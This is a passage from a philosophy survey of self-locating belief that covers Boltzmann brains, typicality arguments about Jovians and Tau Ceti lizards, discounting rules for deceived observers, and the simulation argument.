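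Azhar and colleagues don't want us to believe that we are Boltzmann brains either. They note that a Boltzmann brain with your exact beliefs would almost certainly see its surroundings dissolve in the next moment, so surroundings that last seem to refute any theory that says you are probably one. But an agent that remembers its surroundings lasting could have formed by chance with that memory. They conclude that we can't rule these theories out by logic.

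They reject such theories as useless. Suppose one theory implies that everyone with your beliefs is an ordinary observer, and another implies that nearly all of them are Boltzmann brains. Unless the first theory starts out extremely improbable, only two possibilities are worth considering. Either the first theory is true and you are ordinary, or the second is true and you are a Boltzmann brain. You can do science only in the first case, so there is no point in working on the second theory. This is a good reason for a cosmologist to work on something else, but it gives an agent no reason to be more confident that its memories are accurate.

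### Humans and Jovians

Hartle and Srednicki also argue that assuming we are typical leads to absurd conclusions. Suppose that under one theory, intelligent beings live in Jupiter's atmosphere and vastly outnumber humans, while under another there are no such beings. It seems absurd to reject the first theory just because it would make humans atypical.

Azhar and colleagues agree, and say their principle doesn't lead to this conclusion. Under the principle, an observer should regard herself as typical only of observers in the same subjective state, and we already know we aren't Jovians. They then change the story so that the principle applies. According to theory A, Earth has 100 million people without a "jovian" gene and 100 billion with it. According to theory B, it has only the 100 million without it. Nobody can tell who has the gene. You catch jovian flu, and your doctor, who favours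 theory A, gives you a drug that cures people with the gene but makes everyone else worse. You get worse, which had a probability of 1/1001 on theory A and 1 on theory B. If the doctor was 99% confident in theory A, that confidence should fall to about 9%.

In this version, it seems quite reasonable to conclude that people with the gene probably don't exist. Someone who follows the self-indication rule would agree that your reaction to the drug favours theory B by a factor of 1001. But they would already have favoured theory A by the same factor because of its larger population, so they would accept the doctor's 99% as the probability after the treatment instead of before it.

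Self-sampling rules can't avoid the original story in the same way, because they also count observers whose evidence is different. Dorr and Arntzenius discuss a similar example from Carroll, in which ten trillion intelligent lizards may live on a planet orbiting Tau Ceti. If quadrillions of observers exist elsewhere anyway, the lizards make almost no difference. But if Earth and Tau Ceti are the only places with observers, the fact that we aren't lizards is strong evidence that they don't exist.

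Dorr and Arntzenius defend this conclusion by making the aliens gradually more like us. Suppose a theory says that human-like creatures whose DNA uses three or more base pairs are 10,000 times as likely to evolve as those whose DNA uses two. If we learned of this theory and then found that our own DNA uses two, that would clearly count against it. The same should be true of a theory that predicts many more six-toed creatures than five-toed ones. We have always known how many toes we have, but it shouldn't matter when we learned it. They see no clear reason to treat lizards differently, unless lizards' minds are so unlike ours that it is unclear whether they count as observers.

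The blog post *Self-locating priors, primary intensions, and cosmological measures* gives a different explanation of Carroll's intuition. "Tau Ceti" is our name for a star that we identify by its position relative to us. So the lizard theory implies that the lizards live somewhere other than where we are, and anyone who supposes this shouldn't expect to be a lizard. This explains Carroll's example well and seems to work for Jupiter too. It doesn't help with the theories about toes and DNA, because those give the chances for any solar system without naming one.

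### A bias towards oneself

Dogramaci and colleagues distinguish a strong and a weak form of centre indifference. The strong form gives any two centres in the same world the same ur-prior. The weak form requires this only of centres with the same evidence, which is all Elga needs for the Dr Evil case. Someone who accepts only the weak form can still avoid some sceptical conclusions by being extremely confident from the start that they are an ordinary observer whose evidence nobody else has.

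Dogramaci and colleagues consider a view that rejects both forms and gives deceived centres less probability than undeceived ones in the same world. They argue that the usual reasons for trusting one's own evidence don't extend to other people. One reason is that you couldn't inquire into anything without trusting yourself, and another is that it may be impossible to believe that you are massively deceived. But you can inquire while thinking that other people are deceived, and it is easy to believe this about them. If you accept indifference, you can trust yourself only if you think that most people with evidence like yours aren't deceived. This has strange results. If engineers are close to being able to put large numbers of people in vats, you can trust yourself only if you are confident that the technology will fail or that humanity will end before anyone uses it.

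Their rule adapts the self-indication rule by adding a discount $d$ between 0 and 1:

$$\Pr(i\mid w)=\begin{cases}1/N & \text{if } i \text{ is undeceived}\\ d/N & \text{if } i \text{ is deceived}\end{cases}$$

$N$ is again the largest number of ordinary centres in any world, and the null centre gets the remainder. Suppose $d$ is 0.1 and there are two equally probable worlds, one with two deceived agents and the other with one undeceived agent. The agents' weights total 0.2 in the first world and 1 in the second, so if you exist in one of these worlds, you should be 5/6 confident that you are the undeceived agent. With the same discount, Dr Evil would be 10/11 confident that he is Dr Evil. He should then surrender only if the torture would be more than ten times as bad for him as destroying the Earth would be good.

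A discount of 0.1 doesn't help much with Boltzmann brains, because there are so many of them. If an ordinary observer has $n$ deceived duplicates in the same world, the observer's credence in being the ordinary one, given that world, is

$$\frac{1}{1+nd}$$

With a thousand duplicates, this is only 1/101. For it to reach 1/2 with $n$ duplicates, the discount would have to be $1/n$ or less, so a theory that predicts an astronomical number of duplicates would need an astronomically strong bias.

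Dogramaci and colleagues also apply the discount to the self-sampling rule. In their test case, an undeceived agent is in a green room on Monday and dies that night, and then someone tosses a fair coin. After heads, a new agent wakes on Tuesday in a white room lit to look green. After tails, a new agent wakes in a room that really is green. With a discount of 0.1, the ur-priors are:

| | Biased self-indication | Biased self-sampling |
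|---|---|---|
| Heads, Monday | 1/4 | 5/11 |
| Heads, Tuesday (deceived) | 1/40 | 1/22 |
| Heads, null centre | 9/40 | 0 |
| Tails, Monday | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Tails, Tuesday | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Heads, given that it is Monday | 1/2 | 20/31 |

Both worlds contain two agents, so without the discount, both rules would give heads a probability of 1/2 given that it is Monday. With the discount, only the self-indication version still gives 1/2, which is the chance of heads on a toss that hasn't happened yet.

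### Who counts as deceived

The rule needs a definition of "deceived", and Dogramaci and colleagues don't have a satisfactory one. Suppose you know a wall is white, and you press a button that shines red light on it. If you count as deceived because the wall looks red, a strong enough discount will make you confident that it really is red. It seems better to call agents deceived when the credences that are rational for them are inaccurate. But this is circular, because the discount is supposed to help determine which credences are rational.

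One could avoid the circularity by considering the credences that would be rational without any discount. But under indifference, a Boltzmann brain with evidence like ours should be largely undecided about the outside world. Its credences wouldn't be very inaccurate, so the rule would hardly discount it.

The same problem arises on a smaller scale with the machine that gives every agent in Incubator the note "You are in cell 1". If the agent in cell 2 counts as deceived and the discount is 0.1, an agent in the dark should be 20/21 confident that it is in cell 1. But if the agents know that everyone gets this note, the one in cell 2 has no reason to believe it and so isn't deceived. An agent in the dark should then be only 2/3 confident that it is in cell 1. So we have to know how far the agents should trust the note before we can apply the rule that is meant to work that out.

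### Growing more confident by opening your eyes

The bias also violates Reflection, even when nobody loses any memories. In an example from Dogramaci and colleagues, your eyes are closed and you know that you will see a red wall when you open them. There is a tiny chance that the wall isn't red and trick lighting makes it look red. If only the agent who looks at the trick wall counts as deceived, the rule discounts that agent after you open your eyes but not before. Say you start out 1% confident that the lighting is a trick. With a discount of 0.1, your credence once you see red should be

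$$\frac{0.01\times0.1}{0.01\times0.1+0.99}\approx0.001$$

You knew you would see red, so you have become more confident in the lighting without learning anything you didn't expect. You could also have kept your eyes closed, so you can choose to raise your own confidence just by opening them. The person with the lump could similarly choose to raise theirs, but only by arranging for copies.

One possible remedy is to discount an agent's whole life if the agent is ever deceived. Your credence in the trick is then already low while your eyes are closed, and opening them doesn't change it. But this discount can make your credences differ from known chances. Suppose Harry and Sally wake with their eyes closed and the same evidence, and a fair coin will decide whether both die or both live. If they live, Harry will hallucinate a red room and Sally will see a real one. Multiplying the weight of Harry's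 whole life by 0.1 in the world where they live makes each of them 20/31 confident that they are about to die. Harry's future hallucination shouldn't raise their confidence above 1/2 when the coin is fair.

### Simulations

The same questions arise about computer simulations. According to *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, at least one of three things is true: humans will very probably die out before reaching an advanced "posthuman" stage, posthuman civilisations hardly ever run many simulations of their own history, or we almost certainly live in a simulation. The argument relies on indifference, the principle that if most beings with experiences like yours are simulated, you should think you probably are too.

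In *Are we living in a computer simulation?*, Schwarz thinks this gets the priors wrong. Nobody takes seriously the possibility that the world will match everything we have observed but turn into plum jam tomorrow, or that they are Napoleon on a battlefield, hallucinating a quiet afternoon in a cafe. Our evidence doesn't rule out either possibility, so both must have had very low priors. If simulated people are wrong about having bodies and living among trees, their situation deserves an equally low prior. He also thinks most programs that could simulate a person would produce much poorer and more chaotic experiences than ours, and that we have no right to assume anyone designed the program to do better.

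The philosopher David Chalmers argues that people in a simulation might not be wrong about trees, because a tree could be whatever plays the role of a tree in their world. Schwarz replies that they would still be wrong to think that nothing lies behind the world they know. He compares the outer world that runs the simulation to undetectable angels in a cafe, which we also can't rule out but don't believe in. He admits that if Chalmers is right about trees, believing on scientific grounds that we live in a simulation may not be incoherent, but he doesn't find it plausible.

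Schwarz draws the same conclusion about Boltzmann brains. The physics that seems to predict them also implies that we live on a planet, which is false if we are Boltzmann brains. So we have to reject either our scientific methods or indifference, and he rejects indifference. Elga disagrees. He allows a bias against being deceived when the deception would make us wrong about what the world contains, but not when it would only make us wrong about our own place in it. Schwarz thinks whatever justifies the bias in the first case also justifies it in the second, since a deceived agent and an undeceived one can live in the same world.

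It does seem strange that someone could reasonably dismiss the idea of being a brain in a vat until they learned that such brains existed, and then had to believe they were probably one. But Schwarz's alternative does not help the agents who are deceived. If the bias is strong enough, Dr Evil will stay confident that he is on the moon and refuse to surrender. Dup has the same evidence and the same prior, so he will refuse too, and the Force will torture him.
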